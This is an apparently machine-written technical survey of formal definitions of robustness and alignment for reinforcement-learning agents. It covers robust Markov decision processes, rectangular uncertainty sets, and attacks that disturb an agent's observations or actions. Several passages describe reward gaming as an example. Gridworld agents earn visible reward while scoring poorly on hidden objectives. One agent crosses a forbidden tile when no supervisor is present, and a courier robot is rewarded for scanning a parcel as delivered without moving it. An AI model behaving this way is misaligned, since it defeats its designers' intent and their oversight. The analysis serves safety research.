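# Formal definitions of robustness and alignment for reinforcement-learning agents

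## What must be fixed before a policy can be called robust or aligned?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. People who deploy such agents want the policy to be robust, meaning that it keeps performing well when conditions differ from those in training. They also want it to be aligned, meaning that it performs well on the objective its designers had in mind, which may differ from the one they managed to write down.

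Everyday descriptions of robustness and alignment are too loose to check a particular policy against. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in the survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the phrase "robust reinforcement learning" to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who meant learning that allows for disturbed inputs and errors in the model of the world. They also find four meanings of "safe" in the literature, including consistent performance across conditions and agreement with the task's true objective, so a "safe" agent may be robust, aligned or both. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, frame alignment as the question of how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Formal definitions are meant to give criteria that a policy can be checked against, and most of them start from the same mathematical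 model.

### The decision process

The model is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from the following parts:

- a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$;
- the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- the reward $R(s,a,s')$, a number the agent collects on that step;
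- a starting distribution $p_0$ over states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

"Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to fix the odds of the next state; earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Its value from state $s$ is

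$$V^{\pi}_{R,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\;\big|\;\text{start in }s\,\big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ pays at step $t$. In words: start in $s$, follow $\pi$ indefinitely, add up the discounted rewards, and average over the luck of the draw. Averaging again over the starting distribution gives a single number, $V^{\pi}_{R,P}$. The subscripts matter, because the same policy has a different value under another reward function or other dynamics. Regret is the amount a policy leaves on the table:

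$$\mathrm{Reg}_{R,P}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{R,P}-V^{\pi}_{R,P}.$$

Both terms use the same reward $R$ and dynamics $P$. When $R$ and $P$ are known, a standard theorem guarantees a policy that is optimal from every starting state, is deterministic, and depends only on the current state. Zero regret from every state is therefore attainable in principle.

The last concept is the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair of state and action:

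$$\mu^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Value is then a weighted sum, $V^{\pi}_{R,P}=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a)$, where $\bar R(s,a)$ is the expected one-step reward. The weights $\mu^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)$, which measure how often the policy visits each state-action pair, depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. If the reward function changes, a fixed policy still visits each pair equally often, and only the reward for each visit changes. A change in the dynamics alters the visit frequencies, and it is harder to handle mathematically because value then involves products of transition probabilities from successive steps.

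One of Grand-Clément's examples has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the bad one, and action 2 swaps these probabilities. Both states lead back to the start. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and all other transitions give 0. The policy "always action 1" has value $\gamma p/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is 3.79 when $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.8$. Its discounted visits are then 5.26 to the start, 3.79 to the good state and 0.95 to the bad one. "Always action 2" has value 0.95, so its regret is 2.84, while the regret of "always action 1" is zero.

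If $p$ falls to 0.2, the value of "always action 1" drops to 0.95 and its regret is 2.84. If $p$ stays at 0.8 but the designers wanted visits to the other state all along, the reward of 1 belongs there, and the policy has the same value and regret. We therefore cannot tell from regret alone whether the world changed or the objective was wrong.

### Visible reward and hidden performance

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a test suite around this difference. It covers eight safety problems with nine environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells with two scoring functions. The agent learns from the reward $R$. The performance function $R^*$, which the agent never sees, scores the same behaviour by what the designers want. They call a problem one of robustness if the two functions are identical and one of specification if they differ. $R^*$ serves as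 the intended reward, and a training reward that may differ from it is a proxy reward.

In the side-effects grid, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing it straight down is quicker but wedges it irreversibly in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the grids, reports that this route earns 45 under $R$ and 35 under $R^*$, while the slower route of pushing the box sideways earns 43 under both. The paper reports a wider gap in the absent-supervisor grid, where crossing a forbidden tile while no supervisor is present earns 47 under $R$ and 17 under $R^*$, because only the hidden function $R^*$ still deducts the penalty of 30.

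The lava grid is a robustness problem. The agent learns to cross a bridge over lava, then faces a test map where the bridge has moved by one cell. Nobody disputes the objective, which is to reach the goal and stay out of the lava.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. In four specification grids, including the two just described, both learned to collect high visible reward while scoring poorly on the hidden function. On the shifted lava map, where the reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, the specification failures are weak evidence against the algorithms, which had no mechanism for pursuing a function they never observed.

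They also argue that robustness problems, unlike specification problems, tend to correct themselves. An agent that becomes more robust will probably collect more reward, so training pushes it in that direction, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to repair it. They conclude that specification probably deserves higher priority. The argument seems right about the direction of the incentive, but the incentive affects the agent only if robustness earns more reward during training. In the lava grid, the agent trains on only one map, so its reward gives it no information about the other.

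The performance function $R^*$ measures both task achievement and safety, so an agent that does nothing can score below one that finishes the job unsafely. A high score therefore does not mean that an agent is harmless. Leike and colleagues accept this as a consequence of treating $R^*$ as the ground truth.

The split between specification and robustness problems is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies it to language models that play text versions of the grids. But how a problem is classified depends on how $R^*$ is defined, and papers define it differently. Leike and colleagues (2017) class the off-switch grid as a specification problem because they count performance only on episodes in which nobody interrupts the agent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) treats $R$ and $R^*$ as equal in that grid. It also uses what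 appears to be the whisky grid, where a drink gives the agent 5 points and then makes it move at random, and it takes those points back under $R^*$. The drink has the same effect on the agent in the 2017 version, but there $R$ and $R^*$ are identical and the grid counts as a robustness problem.

### Five places to fill

Comparing $R$ with $R^*$ settles which function is to judge the policy. A usable definition needs more than that. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, call robustness a "multi-place concept": nothing is robust without qualification. Their definition has four parts, namely a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to consider and a tolerance. Write $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D$ for the domain and $\alpha$ for the tolerance. The target is robust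 if

$$d\big(T,\;T \mid do(M=m)\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m\in D,$$

where $d$ measures distance and $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$.

Freiesleben and Grote wrote mainly with supervised prediction in mind, and two choices sit inside the formula that a reinforcement-learning definition has to make in the open. The words "for every" commit it to the worst case. And the formula compares the target with its own undisturbed self, so a policy that earns nothing in all conditions passes perfectly. (They would reply that robustness presupposes good performance under training conditions, which is fair, but the formula does not contain that condition.) Pulling these choices out, and asking separately which objective does the judging, gives five questions that any definition of robustness or of alignment has to answer:

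1. What may vary?
2. Which objective judges the policy?
3. How are the cases combined?
4. What is performance compared with?
5. How large a shortfall is tolerable?

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of over sixty tasks, groups disturbances by what they affect: the state the agent observes, the reward it observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself, meaning both dynamics and reward. A disturbance may be random noise, an adversarial attack, a change in the robot's body, such as a torso lengthened from 0.3 to 0.5, or an outside event such as wind. A policy that withstands one of these need not withstand another, so a claim of robustness has little content unless it lists the disturbances it covers.

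In the scheme of Gu and colleagues, the agent learns from a disturbed reward but is judged on the undisturbed one. By the Gridworlds criterion, this is a specification problem, because the reward the agent sees differs from the one used to judge it. The reward used for judging must therefore be specified separately, even in work that everyone involved considers robustness research. In alignment, which reward to use for judging is the central question and the hardest to answer, because nobody has a written specification of the intended reward outside toy environments. Leike, Krueger and colleagues point out that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

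The ranking of two policies can depend on how one combines their scores across conditions. Suppose there are ten equally likely conditions. One policy scores 9 in nine of them and 1 in the tenth, and a second scores 7 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 8.2 to 7, but the second has the higher minimum, 7 to 1. Robust Markov decision processes use the worst case over a set of possible dynamics. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead averages over dynamics, starting state and reward, treating all three as uncertain from the designer's point of view. Between these two approaches, *Robust Successor Features* (2026) mentions less conservative methods that keep only a quantile of the possible dynamics and take an expectation over it. In the ten-condition example, averaging over the worst two conditions favours the second policy, 7 to 5,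 while averaging over the worst five favours the first, 7.4 to 7.

Regret compares a policy's value with the best achievable value, which is the usual answer to the fourth question in theoretical work. Marklund and colleagues list other baselines that researchers have used, including the worst achievable value, the value if the agent takes no action, the value of acting at random, and the value of some reference policy. They object to using the best achievable value because a policy with large regret might still leave everyone better off than no policy at all, or might do serious damage, and regret alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

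The last thing to fix is the tolerance, a number whose meaning depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every regret ten times larger, so a tolerance of 0.5 means nothing without the reward's scale. Adding a constant to every reward shifts all values equally and leaves regret unchanged. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) specifies all five things in one definition, which calls a policy epsilon-value-aligned if, under the human's reward, its regret is at most epsilon from every state. The starting state varies, regret is measured under the human's reward, "every" makes it a worst case, the comparison is with the best achievable value, and epsilon is the tolerance.

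### A courier with one choice

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel and makes a single decision between three options. A delivered parcel is worth 10. If the robot crosses a bridge, it delivers the parcel with probability $q$, so the bridge is worth $10q$ on average. Normally $q$ is 0.95, but it may be as low as 0.6. If the robot takes the road, it always delivers the parcel, but the delay reduces the value by 2, to 8. It can also stay at the depot and scan the parcel as delivered, which is worth 0 to the people who want the parcel moved.

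Those are the values under the intended reward. The proxy reward, which is used in training, is given for the "delivered" scan. It matches the intended reward for the bridge and the road, and it gives 10 for scanning at the depot.

| Choice | Intended reward, $q=0.95$ | Intended reward, $q=0.6$ | Proxy reward, $q=0.95$ | Proxy reward, $q=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 6 |
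| Road | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Scan at depot | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The episode ends after one decision, so discounting has no effect. A policy is three probabilities that add up to one, and its value in any column is the average of that column's entries weighted by those probabilities.

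## What does it mean for a policy to be robust to a changed environment?

Suppose the courier robot's designers know only that $q$, the chance of a successful bridge crossing, lies between 0.6 and 0.95. Under the intended reward, taking the bridge earns at least 6, taking the road earns 8 regardless of $q$, and staying at the depot earns 0. If the designers rank these choices by the least each can earn, the road comes first. Choosing at random does not improve on the road's minimum. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the bridge and the road earns only 7 when $q$ is 0.6.

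This way of ranking policies is the standard definition of robustness to a changed environment. The uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ contains all the dynamics that the designers consider possible. A policy's worst-case value is the lowest value it gets anywhere in that set, and a maximin policy is one with the highest worst-case value:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{worst}}=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi}_{R,P},\qquad \pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi}_{R,P}.$$

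A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function $P$ with a set of possible ones. The reward $R$ stays fixed, although the same formula could also use a set of possible rewards.

The definition specifies what may vary, which reward is used to evaluate the policy, and how to combine the cases. It has no tolerance and, unlike the rival criterion minimax regret, no baseline, so it ranks policies but doesn't determine when one is robust enough. A designer who needs a yes-or-no answer has to add a threshold. For example, if the courier must earn at least 7, the road policy passes and the bridge policy fails.

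The road's guaranteed return is 1.5 less than the 9.5 the bridge would earn on a normal day. The maximin choice depends entirely on the lowest values of $q$ in the set. If the designers could rule out every $q$ below 0.8, the bridge would be the maximin policy.

### Choosing the set

The set usually comes from data. Designers record transitions, compute the observed frequencies $\hat P$, and admit all dynamics close enough to $\hat P$. In the simplest version, each probability may differ from its estimate by at most $\epsilon$, which can be smaller for transitions that appear more often in the data. Other sets limit the distance between whole distributions, using measures such as the sum of absolute differences or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) combines two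 limits. Each probability may differ from its estimate by at most $\tau$, and the total difference has a cap that grows only with the square root of the number of entries, on the reasoning that independent errors rarely all reach their maximum together.

Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can greatly reduce a policy's value. One of Goyal and Grand-Clement's examples is a stylised treatment problem with five health states, death, and three drug dosages. They scaled the rewards so that the optimal policy for the estimated dynamics earns 100. When each probability could be off by up to 0.05, that policy's worst-case value was 45.75. In their other example, about when to repair a machine as it wears out, errors of up to the same size lowered the optimal policy's value by only about 8 points in the worst case.

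If the set is a confidence region, the worst-case value becomes a statistical guarantee. Suppose the procedure that builds the set captures the true dynamics 95% of the time. Then the maximin policy earns at least its computed worst-case value with probability at least 95%, because that value is the minimum over all dynamics in the set. Grand-Clément poses this result as an exercise.

The guarantee covers only sampling error, and it holds only if the policy runs in the environment that produced the data. A confidence region estimated on the training map of the lava grid would not protect against a bridge that has moved by one cell, because the data contain no evidence of such a map. To cover changes like this, someone has to use judgement to add the new dynamics to the set.

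### Why the general problem is hard

The maximin problem can be read as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and then an imaginary adversary who knows the policy picks dynamics from $\mathcal P$ to make the agent earn as little as possible. The agent's one advantage is that a policy with memory can react to what has happened so far, while the adversary cannot change the dynamics once it has picked them.

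Memory never helps in an ordinary decision process with known dynamics, but it can help when the dynamics are uncertain. Grand-Clément shows this with the three-state example from the previous section, in which action 1 leads from the start to the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$. Suppose $p$ can only be 0 or 1. Without memory, the agent's best policy is to toss a coin on every visit to the start, which gives a worst-case value of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. With memory, it needs to toss only once, because the outcome reveals which $p$ the adversary picked. From then on the agent reaches the good state every time, which raises the worst-case value to 4.29.

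Computation is a worse problem, because for a general uncertainty set even evaluating one given policy is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, turns an old graph problem into a question about worst-case value. The problem is to decide whether a network of one-way streets allows a round trip that visits each of its $n$ junctions once.

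Each junction is a state, the agent has a single action, and the reward is 1 at the home junction and 0 elsewhere. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the streets, provided that the probabilities flowing into each junction also sum to one. This condition keeps the average time between visits home to at most $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of junctions. The adversary minimizes the agent's value by making these visits rare. The lowest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$, requires the agent to return home exactly every $n$ steps, which is possible only if there is a round trip that visits every junction once. An algorithm that could compute worst-case values would therefore determine whether such a trip exists.

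Finding a maximin policy is also NP-hard, even with only two candidate dynamics in the set. Optimising a policy against known dynamics is easy, because a policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another. The value formula treats policy and dynamics almost alike, but the adversary in the street puzzle lacks this freedom, since a change at one junction forces changes at others.

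### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the next-state distribution for each state-action pair can be chosen independently from its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. It is $s$-rectangular if the choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state. Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied the $(s,a)$ version in 1973. The modern theory began with two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem developed the $s$-rectangular case in 2013.

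With independent choices the adversary faces an ordinary decision process of its own, in which picking a distribution plays the part of an action and the agent's losses are its rewards. One can then work state by state. Let $v(s)$ be the worst-case value from state $s$. For a fixed policy under $(s,a)$-rectangularity,

$$v(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

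The minimum can sit inside the sum over actions because the adversary's choice for one action puts no limit on its choice for another. Each action now has a single number attached to it, its worst-case return, and the agent wants the largest possible weighted average of those numbers. It gets that by putting all the weight on the best one. The result is the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

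Without the minimum, this is Richard Bellman's equation for dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem one step at a time. Robust value iteration solves the full equation by starting from any guess for $v$, computing the right-hand side in every state, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Grand-Clément proves that each repetition multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, fifty repetitions leave at most about half a percent of the initial error.

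To work through one step with numbers, suppose each action in the three-state example has its own chance of reaching the good state. The designers estimate this chance at 0.8 for action 1, but they have tried that action only a few times, so they allow any value from 0.6 to 1. They estimate 0.75 for action 2 and, because they have tried it often, allow only 0.7 to 0.8. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0.

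Start with a guess of zero everywhere. After the first sweep the good state has value 1 and the other two states still have value 0. In the second sweep, the update at the start state is:

- action 1, worst case: $0.6\times(0+0.9\times1)+0.4\times(0+0.9\times0)=0.54$;
- action 2, worst case: $0.7\times(0+0.9\times1)+0.3\times(0+0.9\times0)=0.63$.

The new value is 0.63, and the robust choice is action 2 because the designers know less about action 1. An ordinary update using the estimates would have chosen action 1, valued at 0.72 against 0.675 for action 2. Further sweeps bring the value of the start state to 3.32, which action 2 guarantees, while action 1 guarantees only 2.84. If the estimates are right, the robust policy earns 3.55 and the ordinary one earns 3.79.

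### When the policy has to randomise

The derivation shows that under $(s,a)$-rectangularity some maximin policy is deterministic. This can fail when the uncertainty set links the actions within a state. If a single $p$ again governs both actions and can range from 0.2 to 0.8, then always taking action 1 has a worst-case value of 0.95, at $p=0.2$, and always taking action 2 has the same worst-case value, at $p=0.8$. Choosing each action with probability 0.5 reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, so its worst-case value is 2.37. Randomising does better because no single value of $p$ is bad for both actions.

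In the $s$-rectangular case, the minimum can no longer be moved inside the sum over actions, so each update requires solving a small zero-sum game in every state, which is still tractable. If the set is also closed and convex (any blend of two members is a member), Grand-Clément proves that some maximin policy needs no memory and is best from every starting state. The example with $p$ equal to 0 or 1 shows why convexity matters. If the adversary may also choose $p=0.5$, the agent can learn nothing from the first transition, so memory no longer helps and the best worst-case value drops from 4.29 to 2.37.

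Under the same conditions, the agent would do no better by seeing the dynamics before choosing a policy, because some policy and some member of the set are best replies to each other. Goyal and Grand-Clement wrote in 2018 that such a pair might not exist for $s$-rectangular sets, since its existence would imply a deterministic maximin policy. Grand-Clément's 2026 notes prove that it does exist. The implication fails because the adversary's best reply can make several actions equally good. At $p=0.5$, for example, every policy is optimal, but only the coin toss is maximin when $p$ can vary.

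### An adversary who may choose again

So far the dynamics have been unknown but constant. In many applications they drift, and the adversary may then pick a new member of $\mathcal P$ at each step. Grand-Clément shows that the consequences depend on how much the adversary sees before picking.

An adversary who sees the current state and action can choose the member of $\mathcal P$ that is worst for that pair, and a different member at the next step. Links between states or actions in $\mathcal P$ then no longer constrain the adversary. The problem becomes equivalent to one with constant dynamics over a larger set, the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal P$. If the adversary sees the state but must choose before the action, the same holds with the smallest $s$-rectangular set, at least when that set is convex. Memory doesn't help the agent in either case, because the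 dynamics it has observed don't limit what the adversary can choose next.

When an adversary must choose the dynamics before seeing the state, the worst case over constant dynamics can greatly overestimate the worst-case return in an environment that keeps changing. Suppose there are two states, the agent's actions have no effect, and the reward is 1 whenever the state stays the same. The adversary can send both states to the first, send both to the second, or use any mixture of these two dynamics. If it alternates between the two, it can make the state change at every step, so the agent earns 0. If it must keep to one mixture, the lowest return it can force is about 4.99 at $\gamma=0.9$.

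For an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, though, the constant adversary and the changeable one are equally damaging to a policy without memory. A designer who assumes rectangularity to make the computation feasible therefore also protects against an environment that shifts at every step, and gives up some performance for that protection even if the environment is stable.

### Why rectangular sets can be too pessimistic

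The drawback can be serious enough to reverse the judgment of a policy. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent starts in state A or B with equal probability and acts once. In A, its good action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. In B, it can take a safe action with reward 0, or gamble for a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise. The same unknown $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, applies in both states.

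Suppose the agent takes the good action in A and gambles half the time in B. Its value is $\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$ for every $p$, because what it loses in one state it gains in the other. A rectangular set lets the adversary use $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B, a combination that cannot occur, and so assigns this policy a worst-case value of $-\tfrac14$. The policy it recommends instead never gambles and guarantees 0. (If the agent knew that it would start in B, never gambling would be right. With linked states, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts.)

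In medicine such links are common, since a patient's genetics affects the transitions out of every health state. Joel Goh and coauthors introduced $r$-rectangular sets to represent them, in a healthcare application. Each next-state distribution is a known mixture of $r$ underlying distributions, called factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^{i}_{s,a}\,w_i.$$

The weights $u^{i}_{s,a}$ are fixed and add up to one, while the factors $w_i$ are uncertain and vary independently of one another. Many states depend on the same factor, so their transition probabilities change together. Goh and coauthors showed how to evaluate a given policy over such a set, under certain assumptions. Goyal and Grand-Clement later proved that some maximin policy is deterministic and that a version of value iteration finds it efficiently.

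They then computed maximin policies for an $r$-rectangular and an $s$-rectangular set in the machine and treatment problems, and tested both on 10,000 randomly drawn dynamics around the estimate. They drew the errors in two ways, once with a low-rank structure like that of the factors and once independently for each entry. With errors of up to 0.09 per entry, and 100 as the value of the ordinary optimal policy at the estimate, the results were:

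| | Machine, $r$-rectangular | Machine, $s$-rectangular | Treatment, $r$-rectangular | Treatment, $s$-rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the estimate | 100 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Worst case over the policy's own set | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Mean, low-rank errors | 99.86 | 97.69 | 91.26 | 87.26 |
| Mean, independent errors | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the $r$-rectangular model is less conservative. The random tests support this conclusion, since both policies were tested under the same kinds of error and the $r$-rectangular policy had the higher mean every time. The row of worst cases is not evidence for or against it, because each policy was evaluated only on its own set, and the two sets differ in shape and size.

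The machine results also have a less favorable explanation. The $r$-rectangular policy was identical to the ordinary optimal policy, so the comparison is between $s$-rectangular robustness and no robustness. Over the $s$-rectangular set, the ordinary policy's worst case was 85.46, against 86.62 for the robust one. The robust policy therefore did about 1.2 points better in the worst case and about 2.2 points worse at the estimate. That is a poor tradeoff for this machine, but a maximin policy is not designed to maximize an average over random errors, so some loss on that average was to be expected.

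Later work casts doubt on the idea that links between states explain the difference. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) asked which sets allow a Bellman equation. The equation minimises separately in each state, which gives the right value only if a single member of the set attains all of those minima, so that the adversary can do its worst in every state at once. If this has to hold for every reward function, only $s$-rectangular and $(s,a)$-rectangular sets qualify (strictly, sets whose convex hull is rectangular, since adding a point between existing members doesn't help the adversary).

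An $r$-rectangular set passes a weaker test, in which rewards depend on the state and action but not on the next state. With such rewards, the adversary can hurt the agent through factor $w_i$ only by lowering the expected value of the next state, $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')v(s')$, so the same choice of $w_i$ is worst for every state that uses the factor. If rewards depend on the next state, the worst choice can differ between states, as it does for A and B above.

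But when the same choice by the adversary is worst for every state, the links between states never restrain it. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the worst-case value over an $r$-rectangular set then equals the worst-case value over the smallest rectangular set containing it. The rewards in both of Goyal and Grand-Clement's examples do not depend on the next state. A suitably chosen rectangular set would therefore have given the same worst cases and the same policies, so the advantage in the table must come from using a smaller set rather than from linking transitions. In practice, a rectangular set that seems too pessimistic may just be too large.

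Grand-Clément's notes include results from 2026 on a weaker requirement, which drops the Bellman equation and asks only for a policy that is best from every starting distribution. Even then, among closed convex sets with at least two states and two actions, only $s$-rectangular sets provide such a policy for every reward function and discount factor. If the policy must also be deterministic, the convex hull has to be $(s,a)$-rectangular. Both results require good behaviour under all rewards, so a designer with a single task may need much less. Approximate methods are also available for sets that don't meet these conditions.

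### Doubt about the odds and dislike of risk

In a distributionally robust problem, the designers treat the dynamics as random but do not know their distribution. The adversary picks that distribution from a set, and the agent maximises the worst-case average. Grand-Clément shows that this problem reduces to a robust Markov decision process, even though choosing a distribution seems more general than choosing the dynamics directly.

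The courier is the simplest case. Suppose $q$ varies from day to day between 0.6 and 0.95, and the designers know only that its average is at least 0.7. The bridge earns $10q$, so its expected value depends only on the average of $q$ and is at worst 7. An ordinary uncertainty set with $q$ between 0.7 and 0.95 gives the same worst case. The same is true of longer problems in which fresh dynamics are drawn at every step, because there too only the average transition probabilities matter.

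The other approach assumes that the dynamics are known and the designer is risk-averse. Such a designer gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for instance by scoring a policy on the average of its worst eighth of outcomes. This score is a coherent risk measure, and every such measure equals the lowest expected value over some set of altered probability distributions. For the worst eighth, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than eight times as likely as it really is. If the designer applies the measure at each step to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the result is the robust Bellman equation with those altered distributions as $\mathcal P_{s,a}$.

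Suppose the courier's designers are certain that $q$ is 0.95. The bridge then fails 5% of the time, so failures make up 40% of the worst eighth of outcomes, and the average over that eighth is 6. The designers who feared that $q$ might be as low as 0.6 arrived at the same figure. Both groups send the robot by road, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether its designers were unsure of $q$ or averse to risk.

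## What does it mean to be robust to disturbed observations, actions or opponents?

So far we have assumed that the courier robot always has its exact position and that its wheels carry out whatever action its program chooses. A faulty sensor or a slippery road breaks these assumptions, and other robots may react to what the courier does. Robustness is defined differently for each of these three problems.

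### Disturbed observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model sensor error with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the states that a sensor may report when the true state is $s$. An adversary picks one of them, $\hat s$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, while the dynamics and the reward still depend on $s$. Their example is a car that steers by a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. The policy's worst-case value satisfies

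$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Repeated sweeps solve this equation, as they do the robust Bellman equation, with the adversary now choosing which state to report.

A model with disturbed observations suits a car with a bad GPS receiver, while a model with uncertain dynamics suits a car whose weight has changed. When the dynamics are uncertain, the agent knows its true state, but the adversary changes where its actions lead. An adversary that controls only the observations can make the agent do in one state what its policy prescribes for another, so it cannot affect a policy that acts the same way in every state.

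Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states in a ring and two actions, staying put and moving to the next state. Moving out of state 1 earns 1, and so does staying in state 2 or state 3. Nothing else earns anything. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, and the adversary may report any state as any other. The worst-case values are:

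| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay nine times in ten | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last follows from the same arithmetic. When the agent observes the true state, the policy in the top row is optimal and earns 100 from every state. The adversary makes the agent choose wrongly every time by reporting state 1 as state 2 and the other two states as state 1.

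No policy is best from every state. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay there at every step. The adversary can report state 2 as any state, so the policy must be to stay whatever the agent observes. That policy earns nothing from state 1, where choosing by coin toss would earn 50. The agent can't choose its action in each state separately, as it could in an ordinary decision process, because the adversary can make it use the action meant for one state in another.

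The theorem that an optimal policy need not exist has two limits. If the designers fix the starting distribution, a problem with finitely many states and actions still has a maximin policy. The theorem also covers only policies without memory. An agent that can observe and remember its rewards could stay once and, if that earned nothing, move once and then stay for good. This policy ignores the sensor, and it earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and 99 from state 1.

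### Disturbed actions

The action an agent carries out may also differ from the one it chose. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions of this problem, in which a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. The paper presents this as an advantage over robustness to uncertain dynamics, where designers often don't know how to choose the set of possible dynamics.

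In the probabilistic version, the adversary chooses the action instead of the agent with probability $\alpha$ at each step, which resembles a sudden push. This version is a special case of a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set, and Tessler and colleagues prove that at least one maximin policy is deterministic.

For a single decision, this kind of robustness doesn't change which action is best. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the adversary takes control 10% of the time and makes the courier scan the parcel at the depot, which is worth 0. The bridge's expected value falls from 9.5 to 8.55 and the road's from 8 to 7.2, so the bridge is still the best choice. The adversary affects the choice of policy only when its interference does more harm in some states than in others. For example, a robot that takes three steps beside lava, with a 10% chance of being pushed in at each step,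 survives with probability 0.73, so a detour may be worth the extra time.

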